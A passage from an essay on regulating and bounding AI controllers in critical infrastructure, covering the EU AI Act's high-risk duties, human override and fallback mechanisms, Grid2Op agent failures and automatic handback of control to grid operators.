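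Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment postponed the problem without fixing it. Utilities still have to prepare for the same duties, which now take effect later. But Google and Trane's teams had built monitoring, human override and a fallback before the Act existed because they needed them to run the equipment, so much of the extra burden for a careful developer would be documentation and certification. The law is meant to make less careful developers do the engineering too.

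A compromise is to allow learned control only within set boundaries. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) argues that AI should have only "bounded autonomy" in critical infrastructure, because AI systems built for ordinary, statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures and crises beyond what their training assumed. This agrees with the Grid2Op results, where agents that managed routine congestion well often failed after sudden line losses. It is hard to recognize the boundary in time. The Iberian collapse was too fast for a person to diagnose the problem and take over from a controller, so a limit meant for such an event would have to be automatic and take effect well before the crisis, for example by returning control to the operators as soon as the voltage leaves its normal range.
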